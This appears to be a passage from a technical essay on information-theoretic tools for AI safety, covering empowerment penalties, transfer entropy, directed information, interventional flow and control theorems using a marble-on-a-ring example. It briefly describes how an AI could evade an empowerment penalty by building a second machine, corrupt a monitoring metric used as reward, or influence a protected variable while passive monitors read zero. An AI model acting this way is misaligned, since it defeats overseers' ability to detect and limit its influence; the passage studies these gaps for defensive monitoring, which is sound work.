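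The method therefore discourages gaining power and making irreversible changes, two of the most worrying things an AI could do. It does not bound optimization, because the sighted controller achieves 4 bits with no penalty. It also covers only the agent's own abilities, so an agent could build a second machine to do its work while keeping its own abilities roughly constant.

### Protecting people's empowerment

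Another approach is to have the AI preserve or increase people's empowerment, rather than to limit the AI's own. Turner and colleagues cite work on computer games in which characters behaved like adversaries when they minimized a player's empowerment and helpfully when they maximized it. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Later assistants were rewarded for the variety of final states a person could reach, which is easier to calculate than empowerment. This approach is attractive because an assistant can help people without working out what they want.

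The panel of useless switches is the main argument against having an assistant simply maximize a person's empowerment. Real environments contain a vast number of details that a person could control but doesn't care about, so such an assistant could go wrong in many ways. Measuring empowerment only over things that matter to people would help, but someone would then have to decide what those things are, which reintroduces the need to specify goals.

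Helping one person can also harm others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments.

This can happen on the ring when two people each add a shift to the same marble without knowing the other's choice. If one person uses all 16 shifts equally often, the marble is equally likely to end in any slot whatever the other does, so the other has no empowerment. If the first person uses only shifts of 0 and 8 and the second uses only shifts of 0 to 7, the first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 3. When their choices are independent, their combined empowerment can never exceed 4 bits, so once they reach that limit, an assistant can raise one person's share only by lowering the other's.

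Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, define an agent's empowerment in a group by treating the other agents' actions as noise. Each agent adjusts how it chooses actions to suit the others until none can gain by changing. They simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic cord. When each agent maximized its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to stand upright and hold the other down. Agents of similar strength could both end upright. When the right-hand agent instead maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent ended upright even in cases where it was too weak to get there alone.

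In a simulated flock, 125 agents that each maximized their own empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 100 in which one agent was the leader and all the others maximized its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the flock, while the rest lined up with one another and gave up their freedom of direction. These are simple physical models, but they support the finding about bystanders. An assistant that serves one user should therefore also account for its effects on everyone else.

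Individual power avoids the problems of useless switches and rewired controls because it counts only goals that people can attain. Heitzig and Potham propose it as an objective for AI systems, summed over people and time. However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could manipulate the choice of which goals count, and they do not claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

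They suggest a more modest use, monitoring how much power the users of a deployed system retain. This requires only two numbers from the system's records: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals are satisfied in an average interaction, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. With four possible goals and one satisfied per interaction, a given goal would be satisfied by chance 25% of the time. If people succeed 90% of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If success drops to 50%, this lower bound falls to 0.21 bits, which would be a warning that users are losing control.

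If people never succeed, though, the figure rises again to 0.42 bits, because consistently missing a goal also reveals it. One therefore also has to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the figure as a reward in training, since training would then reward a system for corrupting the measurement.

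## Transfer entropy and causal information flow

Calculating empowerment requires a model of how actions affect the world, or the chance to experiment. Researchers who study brains or cells often have only records of how two processes changed over time. Transfer entropy is one of the most widely used ways to judge from such records how much one process influences another. The same calculation would also be useful if it could show whether an AI system is influencing something it should leave alone.

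Mutual information cannot do this, because it is symmetric, and because two processes may share information only through a common cause. The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), therefore counted only what the source adds to what the target's own past already reveals:

transfer entropy = H(target's next state | target's past) − H(target's next state | both pasts)

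This is the mutual information between the source's past and the target's next state, given the target's past. (The name is misleading, as *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) complains, because the quantity is an information and not an entropy.)

In the following pair of series, V copies U one step later.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
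| U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we use one past value of each series. V starts at 0 in four of the eight steps, and its next value is 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. The same is true of the four steps where V starts at 1, so V's last value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next value. Knowing U's last value as well removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from U to V is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from V to U is 0 bits, because U's next value is 0 half the time whatever the last values of U and V were.

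If we use three past values of V instead, the estimate from U to V falls to 0 bits. Each run of three values is followed by another value only once, so V's past seems to predict V perfectly and U adds nothing. V still copies U, but nine values are too few to show it. With ten past values of each series, there are about two million combinations to count. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) notes that this growth in combinations rules out long histories in practice.

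### Heartbeats and breathing

Schreiber first tested transfer entropy on simulated chains in which only the neighbour on one side drove each element. Against the direction of the coupling, transfer entropy was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. At one strength, the elements settled into a regular alternation. Neighbours then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because each element's past already predicted its next state. Although the elements were still coupled, Schreiber counted this as a success because no new information was passing along the chain.

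For continuous measurements, Schreiber estimated the probabilities by counting how often similar combinations of values occurred. One data set recorded the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath. This fitted the patient's breathing, which came in bursts that seemed to begin when the heart rate crossed some threshold. Schreiber warned that both signals might be responding to a common trigger.

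Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, reanalysed these data after splitting transfer entropy into a part that depends on the target's current state and a part that does not. The state-independent part was consistent with zero in both directions. Heart rate made the most difference to breathing when chest volume was low, somewhat less when it was high, and hardly any near the average. When they added blood oxygen as another source, it contributed essentially nothing beyond what heart rate could explain.

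To judge which of two processes drives the other, cell biologists subtract the transfer entropy in one direction from the transfer entropy in the opposite direction.

### Transfer entropy against steering

On the ring, the source is the shift A and the target is the marble's position, which is X before the move and Y after it. The transfer entropy is

I(Y;A|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,A) = H(A|X)

The start and the shift together determine the final slot, so H(Y|X,A) is zero. From a known start, each shift leads to a different slot, so the uncertainty about Y equals the uncertainty about A. This gives 4 bits for the random controller and 0 for the constant and sighted ones, the same as their effective empowerment from a known start. The sighted controller therefore scores lower than the random one, even though it is the only one that steers.

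Anyone who knows where the marble was can predict both the sighted controller's shift and the result, so learning the shift adds no information about the result. Mistakes raise the transfer entropy. It rises to about 0.86 bits if the controller picks the right shift nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random.

Williams and Beer connect the same formula, I(Y;A|X), to control theory, where it measures how freely a controller can move a system among its states. A controller on the ring can reach the maximum of 4 bits only by varying its shifts, which is different from choosing the shift that serves a goal. All 4 of the random controller's bits belong to the part that depends on the target's state, because knowing that the shift was 5 doesn't help predict where the marble ends unless one also knows where it started.

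### One bit from two sources

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow, by which they mean information in the target that can be attributed to the source's past alone. In their first example, U is a series of fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and each new value of V is the exclusive OR (XOR) of the previous values of U and V, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is equivalent to a ring with two slots, where V is the current position and U is a random controller that moves it to the other slot when U is 1.

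The transfer entropy from U to V is 1 bit. U's past and V's past together predict V's next value, but neither helps predict it alone. If one conditions on U's past first, the same bit seems to come from V. James and colleagues conclude that the bit can't be attributed to either source alone.

Synergy is information that is available only when one knows both sources. As Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013) stress in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, conditioning on one source removes the information that both sources provide, but it also adds their synergy. Transfer entropy is therefore the source's unique contribution plus the synergy. Shannon's theory has no formula for separating the two, and researchers have not agreed on one. Under the formula that Williams and Beer use, two coin tosses provide 1 bit of overlapping information about a target that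 simply records both, even though the tosses are independent.

Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, found that synergy is common among normally distributed variables, not just in special cases like XOR. For example, if two independent sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with a target, each provides about 0.21 bits of information about it, but together they provide 0.5 bits.

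The second example from James and colleagues uses three series, U, V and W. U and V are independent coin tosses, and each new value of W is the XOR of their last tosses. Here the transfer entropy from each coin to W is 0. Conditioning on the other coin as well raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit. This attributes a total of 2 bits to the coins, although each value of W contains only 1 bit.

The first example is fairly harmless for someone checking whether a system has an influence. It may be wrong to attribute the 1 bit to U alone, but changing a toss would still change V. The zero in the second example is dangerous because it would lead them to miss a real influence, since changing either coin would change W.

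*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) checks all 16 ways of computing one binary output from two random binary inputs.

| Type of gate | Number of gates | Entropy of output | Transfer entropy from each input | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one input matters | 6 | 0 or 1 bit | correct | 0 |
| AND, OR and similar | 8 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |
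| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

When the output was also one of the inputs, transfer entropy attributed unequal amounts of information to the inputs. For an AND function, it attributed 0.5 bits to the outside input and 0.31 bits to the output's own past, although both affect the result equally.

How much this matters depends on which gates a system uses. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved small digital circuits to detect motion or locate a sound. In 100 attempts at each task, they obtained 98 perfect circuits for motion and 71 for sound. Transfer entropy calculated from the circuits' recorded activity missed some real connections and suggested some false ones, and how large the error was depended strongly on the task.

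### Choosing what to condition on

Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, a paper first posted in 2024, tried to repair the measure by conditioning on every possible set of other variables and keeping the smallest result:

score of a set of sources = min over S of I(sources; target | S)

S ranges over every subset of the remaining variables, including the empty one. A source scores above 0 only if it gives information about the target for every choice of S. In the XOR example, each coin scores 0 because it gives no information when S is empty, but the pair scores 1 bit. Kořenek and colleagues would draw this as a single link from the pair to the target.

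The result still depends on the probabilities of the inputs. If the second coin lands on 1 with probability 0.8, the first coin's score rises from 0 to 0.28 bits, even though the XOR gate is unchanged. The number of sets also doubles with each added variable, so twenty other variables require about a million calculations for each source.

The repair does not help on the ring. For the random controller, the shift alone scores 0 bits, and the shift and start together score 4 bits. For the sighted controller, even the pair scores 0, because the marble always ends in slot 0. Its final position therefore has no entropy and shares no information with any other variable, and perfect control will defeat every measure of this kind in the same way, since they all rely on variation in the outcome.

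### Prediction or cause

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, defend transfer entropy by narrowing its interpretation to how much knowing the source helps predict the target. Quantifying how much the target would change if somebody changed the source requires a different measure.

Transfer entropy and a causal measure gave different results on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and their neighbours'. Under the rule used, most of the row repeats a pattern every four steps, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. Transfer entropy was strong at the gliders and almost vanished in the background, where each cell's past predicts its next state. The causal measure was about equally strong in both, since changing a neighbour would change a cell in either place. For influence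 from one cell to the next on the right, transfer entropy calculated with 16 past states averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after conditioning on the receiving cell's other neighbour. The causal measure gave 0.523 bits. With only one past state, the conditioned transfer entropy was 0.521 bits, nearly the same as the causal measure.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because James and colleagues also accept that transfer entropy measures how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. Schreiber contributed to the confusion by presenting the measure as able to "distinguish driving and responding elements".

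### Directed information

James Massey's directed information, defined in 1990, deals with feedback. Ordinary channel theory measures communication by the mutual information between everything sent and everything received. If the sender can see what has already arrived and respond to it, this number also counts information that travelled backwards. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) recounts how Massey found that the usual definition of a channel had ruled out feedback altogether. Massey's measure adds up, over time, what the source's history reveals about each new value of the target:

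I(U→V) = Σ I(U₁…Uₜ; Vₜ | V₁…Vₜ₋₁)

Each term in the directed information is like a transfer entropy with an unlimited history, except that it also includes the source's present value. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, illustrate the difference from mutual information with two processes, where V is a series of coin tosses and U repeats V's previous toss. Over ten steps, their mutual information is 9 bits, while the directed information is 0 bits from U to V and 9 bits from V to U. In general, the mutual information is the directed information from U to V plus the directed information from V's past to U.

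*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) uses this measure to calculate how much secret information an interactive program leaks. It does not use mutual information because feedback increases mutual information without being part of what the program transmits.

On the ring, the directed information from the controller to the marble is again H(A|X), so the sighted controller still scores 0. From the marble to the sighted controller, it is I(X;A) = 4 bits, because the controller's shift reveals where the marble started. For the random controller, the directed information is 4 bits to the marble and 0 bits back, and for the constant controller it is 0 both ways. Directed information shows that the sighted controller responds to the marble, but not that it affects where the marble goes.

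*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (Maxim Raginsky, 2011) describes another use for the backward flow. It equals the average KL divergence between what we would expect after seeing the source behave in some way and what would happen if we forced it to behave that way. If we see the sighted controller choose a shift of 5, we can infer that the marble started in slot 11 and will end in slot 0. If we force a shift of 5, the marble could have started and could end in any slot, so the divergence is 4 bits. When the backward flow is zero and nothing outside the record affects both processes, we can learn the effects of forcing the source's behavior just by observing it.

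### Experimenting instead of watching

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced observation with intervention. They compare their measure to adding dye to a river to see where the water goes. Writing do(a) for setting a variable to a by force, they define the information flow from A to B, with other variables S held fixed, as

Σ p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a),do(s)) log₂[p(b|do(a),do(s)) / p̄(b|do(s))]

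where p̄(b|do(s)) is the average of p(b|do(a),do(s)) over the values of a. One fixes S, sets A to each of its values, records how B responds, and calculates the mutual information between the settings and the responses.

In one of their examples, two machines each display a 0 or a 1 and start with different digits. In the first version, each machine copies the other's digit at every step. In the second, each machine flips its own digit regardless of the other. Both versions produce the same alternating record, and transfer entropy is zero in both. The information flow over a single step, measured by holding one machine's digit fixed and setting the other's, is 1 bit in the first version and 0 in the second.

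With intervention, the sighted controller's flow on the ring is still 0. The formula weights each shift by p(a|do(s)), how often the controller would choose it from that start, and the sighted controller would choose only one. If the experimenter sets all 16 shifts equally often, every controller scores 4 bits, because the experiment then measures how shifts move marbles, whichever controller is used. The controller's empowerment is the largest flow that any distribution of shifts could produce.

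One can test the controller itself by intervening on whether it is connected. Suppose the marble starts in a random slot, and a switch connects the controller half the time and otherwise leaves the marble alone. With the sighted controller, the marble ends in slot 0 with probability 17/32 and in each other slot with probability 1/32. The flow from the switch to the final slot is about 0.83 bits, compared with 0 for either blind controller.

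| Measure | Constant | Random | Sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, shift to marble | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Directed information, marble to shift | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Information flow, controller's own shifts, start fixed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information flow, experimenter's shifts, start fixed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Information flow, on/off switch, random start | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

Of the rows that measure influence on the marble, only the last identifies the controller that steers. The flow in that row cannot exceed 1 bit, however small the target, because a switch has only two positions. So it can detect steering but measures its strength poorly.

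Information flow also has critics. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that intervening disturbs the system, so it is unclear how much information flows when nobody intervenes, and proposes a measure that avoids intervention. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that holding other variables fixed isolates a direct effect but cannot measure the natural indirect effect, which passes through those variables. James and colleagues conjecture that the measure also confuses joint influence with individual influence.

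### Checking a protected variable

Suppose the controller must not touch the marble. All three controllers break this rule, but transfer entropy calculated from a record of their behaviour is 0 for two of them. The switch test works if the experimenter also sets the marble's starting slot, so that each marble the controller moves can be compared with one that starts in the same slot and is left alone. The flow is 1 bit for the constant controller and 0.83 bits for the random one. For the sighted controller, which leaves a marble alone only if it is already in slot 0, the flow averaged over starting slots is 0.94 bits.

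A zero from passive data therefore doesn't rule out a causal effect. The system may always act in the same way, or respond so reliably to the protected variable that its actions seem redundant. It may hold the variable constant, or act jointly with something unrecorded, as in the XOR example. Lizier and Prokopenko add the case of a short circuit that starts a fire only when there is flammable material nearby. If the short circuit and the flammable material never occur together in the data, no link will appear. A positive value is more useful because it gives a reason to investigate, but a common cause can also produce one.

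Directed information can help show whether a record is enough to replace an experiment. If it shows no flow from the protected variable back to the system, and no outside factor affects both, observation gives the same answer as experiment for the actions the system has taken. The record must also cover the actions of concern in the relevant circumstances. The sighted controller's record is not enough, because the controller's shifts depend on the marble and it only ever uses one shift from each start.

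Engineers can intervene more easily than neuroscientists, because they can often replace an AI system's outputs or rerun the same situation without it. They still have to choose how to weight the actions they try. Suppose a system disturbs a protected variable at random once in a million steps. If actions are weighted by how often they occur, the information flow is only about 0.00002 bits per step, which is easy to mistake for zero. If the experimenter triggers the disturbance half the time, the flow is 1 bit. But the experimenter has to know which action to trigger, and nobody can list all such actions for a large AI system. This is one reason to consider objectives that reward only effects along permitted causal paths.

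## How much observation a controller needs

The sighted controller can bring the marble to slot 0 every time only because it sees where the marble starts. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured a controller's success by how much it reduces the entropy of the system it acts on. They proved that each bit the controller gathers by observing the system can add at most one bit to the largest reduction possible without observation.

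A controller can reduce entropy without reaching the goal. One that always sends the marble to slot 15 reduces entropy by 4 bits, just as the sighted controller does. But any controller that reliably produces one outcome from many starting states must reduce entropy, so a limit on entropy reduction also limits that kind of control.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state of the system at the start, A the controller's action and Y the state afterwards. The theorem is

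H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is zero for a blind policy. Earplugs reduce sound without responding to it, so any entropy reduction they achieve is at most B. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse, so their action contains information about it. The theorem resembles the limit on how much a shared cue can increase a population's growth rate.

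Touchette and Lloyd's proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) uses the fact that a sighted controller, once it has chosen an action, has the same effect as a blind controller that always takes that action, acting on a system with a narrower range of starting states.

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller chooses a particular action a. The uncertainty about the start is then H(X|a), and the uncertainty about the result is H(Y|a). A blind controller that always chose a would get the same results from the same starts, so H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.
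2. This holds for every action. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the controller chooses them, gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A), which completes the proof.

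On the ring, a fixed shift only rearranges the probabilities of the slots, so it leaves the entropy unchanged whatever the starting distribution. Choosing shifts at random cannot reduce the entropy either. B is therefore 0, and a controller cannot reduce the entropy by more than the information it has about the starting slot.

Suppose we write the starting slot as four binary digits and show the controller only the first two. These digits reveal which quarter of the ring holds the marble: slots 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 or 12–15. The controller can then shift the marble by 0, 12, 8 or 4 slots respectively, so that it always ends up in slots 0–3. With 2 bits of observation, the controller reduces the entropy by 2 bits, from 4 to 2.

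A controller can also waste information. If it shifts the four quarters by 0, 4, 8 and 12 slots instead, the marble ends in slots 0–3 or 8–11, and the entropy falls only to 3 bits. The final slot reveals 1 bit about which shift the controller chose, which on the ring is exactly the amount wasted. Touchette and Lloyd proved more generally that when all actions change the entropy equally, a controller wastes nothing only if the final state reveals nothing about its action.

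A controller can also waste information by overcorrecting in response to a noisy sensor. Suppose it tries to move a point to zero, and the point's position and the sensor's error are normally distributed with equal spread. A reading then contains half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the point back by the full reading, it replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error, so the entropy doesn't change. If it moves the point back by half the reading, the entropy falls by half a bit, the most that the theorem allows.

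B can also be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences grow over time. If every available action doubles the spread of possible positions, even the best blind policy increases the entropy by 1 bit at each step. A controller has to gather at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the entropy from growing.

### A guessing game with five-bit strings

On the ring, each bit of observation can be worth the same amount, but this is not true in general. Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string. If the player's string matches, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player wants the printed string to have as little entropy as possible.

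A player who sees nothing should enter any string except 00000, such as 11111. The computer then prints 00000 twice as often as any other string and never prints 11111, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s, which makes a match more likely.

| Digits seen | Final entropy | Reduction | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
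| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

B is 1 bit in this game. If the computer picks 00000 or 11111 with equal probability, a player who always enters 11111 always gets 00000, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

The first digit reduces the final entropy by only 0.09 bits, while the last reduces it by 2.83 bits. One more bit of observation can therefore reduce the entropy by much more than one bit. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction.

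The theorem can also help detect whether a system is observing its surroundings. Someone who sees only that a player reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits can conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string, though the player actually has 4. A different starting distribution gives a better estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches them and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, which proves that the player has at least 3 bits.

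### Fifty bits that unlock a million

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a controller can gain from one bit of observation, and conjectured that it can gain at most one. To measure optimization, Wentworth imagined giving the controller a random goal and letting it choose its actions based on the goal and what it observes. The number of bits of optimization is the maximum number of bits of information the outcome can carry about the goal.

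The conjecture holds for a ring with two slots. If the controller cannot see where the marble starts, the final slot is random whatever the controller does, so the final slot carries no information about the goal. Seeing the start gives the controller one bit of observation and lets it put the marble in either slot, which adds one bit of optimization because the final slot now carries one bit of information about the goal.

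Wentworth then found a counterexample with suggestions from Yair Halberstadt. Suppose a channel can carry a message of a million bits, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password; otherwise it outputs zero. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who knows the password conveys a million bits. Observing the 50-bit password therefore adds about a million bits of optimization.

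This does not contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Suppose the password protects a million random bits, and anyone who enters it can overwrite them with a message of their choice. A controller that knows the password reduces the entropy by a million bits. But B is also a million bits, because it covers starting distributions in which the password is fixed, and a blind controller that always enters that password can overwrite everything. The theorem therefore limits the reduction to 1,000,050 bits, which is correct but of little use. When the password is random, the best blind policy reduces the entropy by only about a billionth of a bit.

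The theorem would be false if B were defined using only the actual starting distribution, although that definition would be more useful. Suppose we change the guessing game so that a wrong guess makes the computer print a random string other than 00000. Let the computer pick one of two strings with equal probability, giving a starting entropy of 1 bit. A player who can see which string it picked always matches it and reduces the entropy to 0. A blind player does best by entering one of the two strings, which raises the entropy to about 3.48 bits. B would then be −2.48 bits, and the sighted player's reduction could be at most −1.48 bits, but that player achieves a reduction of 1 bit.

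One objection to the counterexample is that locks are artificial, since somebody has to arrange the world so that a short password has large effects. A controller also has to know how the lock works, which might take more bits to write down than the password. But regular rules have short descriptions, however many things they apply to. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process takes few bits and makes it possible to produce vast quantities of ammonia for fertilizer and explosives. This is knowledge about how the world works, whereas I(X;A) counts only information about the world's current state. A controller can therefore know a great deal of chemistry while I(X;A) stays low.

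The theorem also becomes trivial if we replace entropy with expected utility. The expected gain from any policy is an average over pairs of starting states and actions, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind controller achieves that gain if it always takes the action in that pair and happens to start in the matching state. Information about the starting state therefore never lets a controller exceed the blind maximum.

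### Steering towards a goal

A 2026 generalization of the theorem addresses some of these problems. It replaces entropy with the KL divergence between a goal distribution and the distribution of outcomes that a policy achieves. For each starting state, one calculates

D(goal || achieved)

and then averages over the starting states. The result is the policy's loss. If the goal is certain success, the loss in each state is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of success from that state. The theorem is

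best blind loss − achieved loss ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The best blind loss now uses the actual starting distribution. An iterative procedure can calculate it to any accuracy if every outcome in the goal is possible from every start. The correction depends on how far the policy falls short of the goal and is zero for a policy that reaches the goal exactly.

In one example, it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day. The best blind policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. (Always taking the umbrella would never succeed on a dry day, which makes the loss infinite.) An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of about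 0.01 bits, an improvement of about 0.99 bits. If that agent always goes out, its choices contain about 0.92 bits of information about the weather, which is less than the improvement, so the theorem would be false without the correction.

The original theorem provides no useful limit here. A policy of always staying at home always fails, so its outcome has zero entropy and B is 1 bit. The successful agent reduces the entropy by less than that, 0.92 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent knows nothing about the weather.

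A service with six equally likely faults, each needing a different repair, illustrates the difference between the theorems. A system that always chooses the right repair reduces the entropy by log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. But if only the other five faults can occur, applying the first repair blindly always fails, so the outcome is certain and B is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The original theorem therefore shows only that the system has at least 0.26 bits of information about the fault. Under the generalized theorem, the best blind loss is 2.58 bits and the system's loss is zero, so the system must have at least 2.58 bits, which is the amount it actually has.

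The password example also turns out as Wentworth originally expected. If the goal is to send one particular message, the best blind policy has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of success, a loss of 50 bits, while a sender who knows the password has zero loss. The 50 bits of observation remove 50 bits of loss because this measure depends on the sender's chance of success, not on how many messages the sender could have chosen.

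### Does a good regulator need a model?

Information about the current state falls far short of a model of how the world works. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) makes the stronger claim that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) argues that their proof doesn't support this claim.

Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that observes the state of a system and chooses an action to minimize the entropy of the outcome. A regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall, so the best regulators produce a single outcome from each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but choosing randomly among them doesn't lower the entropy, so the simplest of the best regulators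 always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

By this definition, a regulator that copies its input is a model, and so is one that ignores its input. For example, a controller that always pressed the button that sends the marble to slot 0 from anywhere would achieve zero entropy. It would also always take the same action in the same state, so it would count as a model of the ring even though it contained no information about the marble. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes this assumption and allows outcomes to be partly random.

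Wentworth's repaired version gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary of them, and only later learns which task it faces. It must perform every possible task as well as the data allow, while storing as little as possible. If the tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the system matters for at least one of them, the summary must contain exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the data.

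On the ring, suppose the controller sees the marble's starting slot but learns the target slot only after the marble is out of sight. It has to remember the exact start, which takes 4 bits. If the target is always one half of the ring or the other, the controller only needs to remember which half the marble started in, which takes 1 bit.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets the claim that every good regulator has a model. It calls an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, given a suitable start, stay forever within a set of good states. An observer can list the environment states that may accompany each internal state of the agent while regulation continues, and treat that list as the agent's beliefs. These beliefs stay consistent as the agent acts and receives new sensor readings.

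Their theorem covers every good regulator in a deterministic world, but the model can be trivial. A doorstop observes nothing and has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" never change. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the interpretation depends on the observer's choices as well as on the system. Because the theorem covers cases like the doorstop, it applies broadly but is a poor guide to how much a regulator must observe.

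Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses the length of the shortest program that produces a system's output. Let Δ be the number of bits by which this length falls when a regulator is switched on, and let M be the number of bits that the descriptions of the regulator and the world have in common. If shorter programs are more likely in advance, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most

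C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator and the world almost certainly have a lot of information in common.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the limit applies to each pair separately and there may be a huge number of them. Suppose a machine outputs a particular string of N random bits unless somebody presses its mute button, and the regulator always presses the button. Δ is then about N, although the regulator has almost no information about the machine. Each such machine is very improbable, but there are about 2^N of them, one for each string, so together they need not be improbable. As with Conant and Ashby's theorem, a simple button lets a regulator succeed without a model.

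### Limiting what a system observes

Limiting a system's observations limits what it can steer, by an amount that depends on what it could do blind, without any observations. Suppose a system has an n-bit sensor and a goal that it either achieves or doesn't. A blind system could guess the sensor's reading at random and act on the guess, which would be right one time in 2ⁿ. So the sensor can make success at most 2ⁿ times as likely as it is under the best blind policy from the same starting distribution.

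On the ring, the best blind policy reaches slot 0 one time in 16, and a controller that sees 2 bits can raise this to at most one in four. Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's limit, this one is also informative for the password, where seeing 50 bits can raise the chance of success from one in 2⁵⁰ to certainty.

The allowed factor doubles with each bit observed, so the guarantee is practical only for sensors that supply very few bits. To keep the chance of a disaster below one in a million when a system receives 10 bits, an engineer would have to show that no blind policy causes it more than about once in a billion tries. A single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can contain up to 10,000 bits, and a guarantee that allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ rules out almost nothing. Observations also accumulate, so a system that receives 1 bit per second could receive 3,600 bits in an hour.

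Controlling which information a system receives is more promising. *Fundamental Performance Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control and Policy Learning* (Majumdar and Pacelli, 2022) measures how much task-relevant information a robot's sensors provide, and proves that this amount limits the highest expected reward the robot can achieve. A system with an excellent camera still cannot open a lock reliably if nothing it sees helps it find the password. But an engineer has to know which information matters for the outcomes they want to prevent, which is hard when a system might find unexpected ways to cause them.

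Removing sensors is also not enough if the system already has the information. A password learned during training is as useful as one read from a camera, and I(X;A) includes both. Limiting observation doesn't help when no observation is needed, as with the button that always sends the marble to slot 0. In such cases, the limit has to apply to the system's outputs or their effects.

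## Limiting optimization to a channel

Restricting a system to a channel can mean narrowing its output, such as by letting an AI answer only yes or no. It can also mean letting the system pursue its goal only along permitted causal paths, however wide its output. For example, a recommendation system might be allowed to get clicks by offering good articles, but not by changing its users' tastes.

### Optimization shrinks with distance

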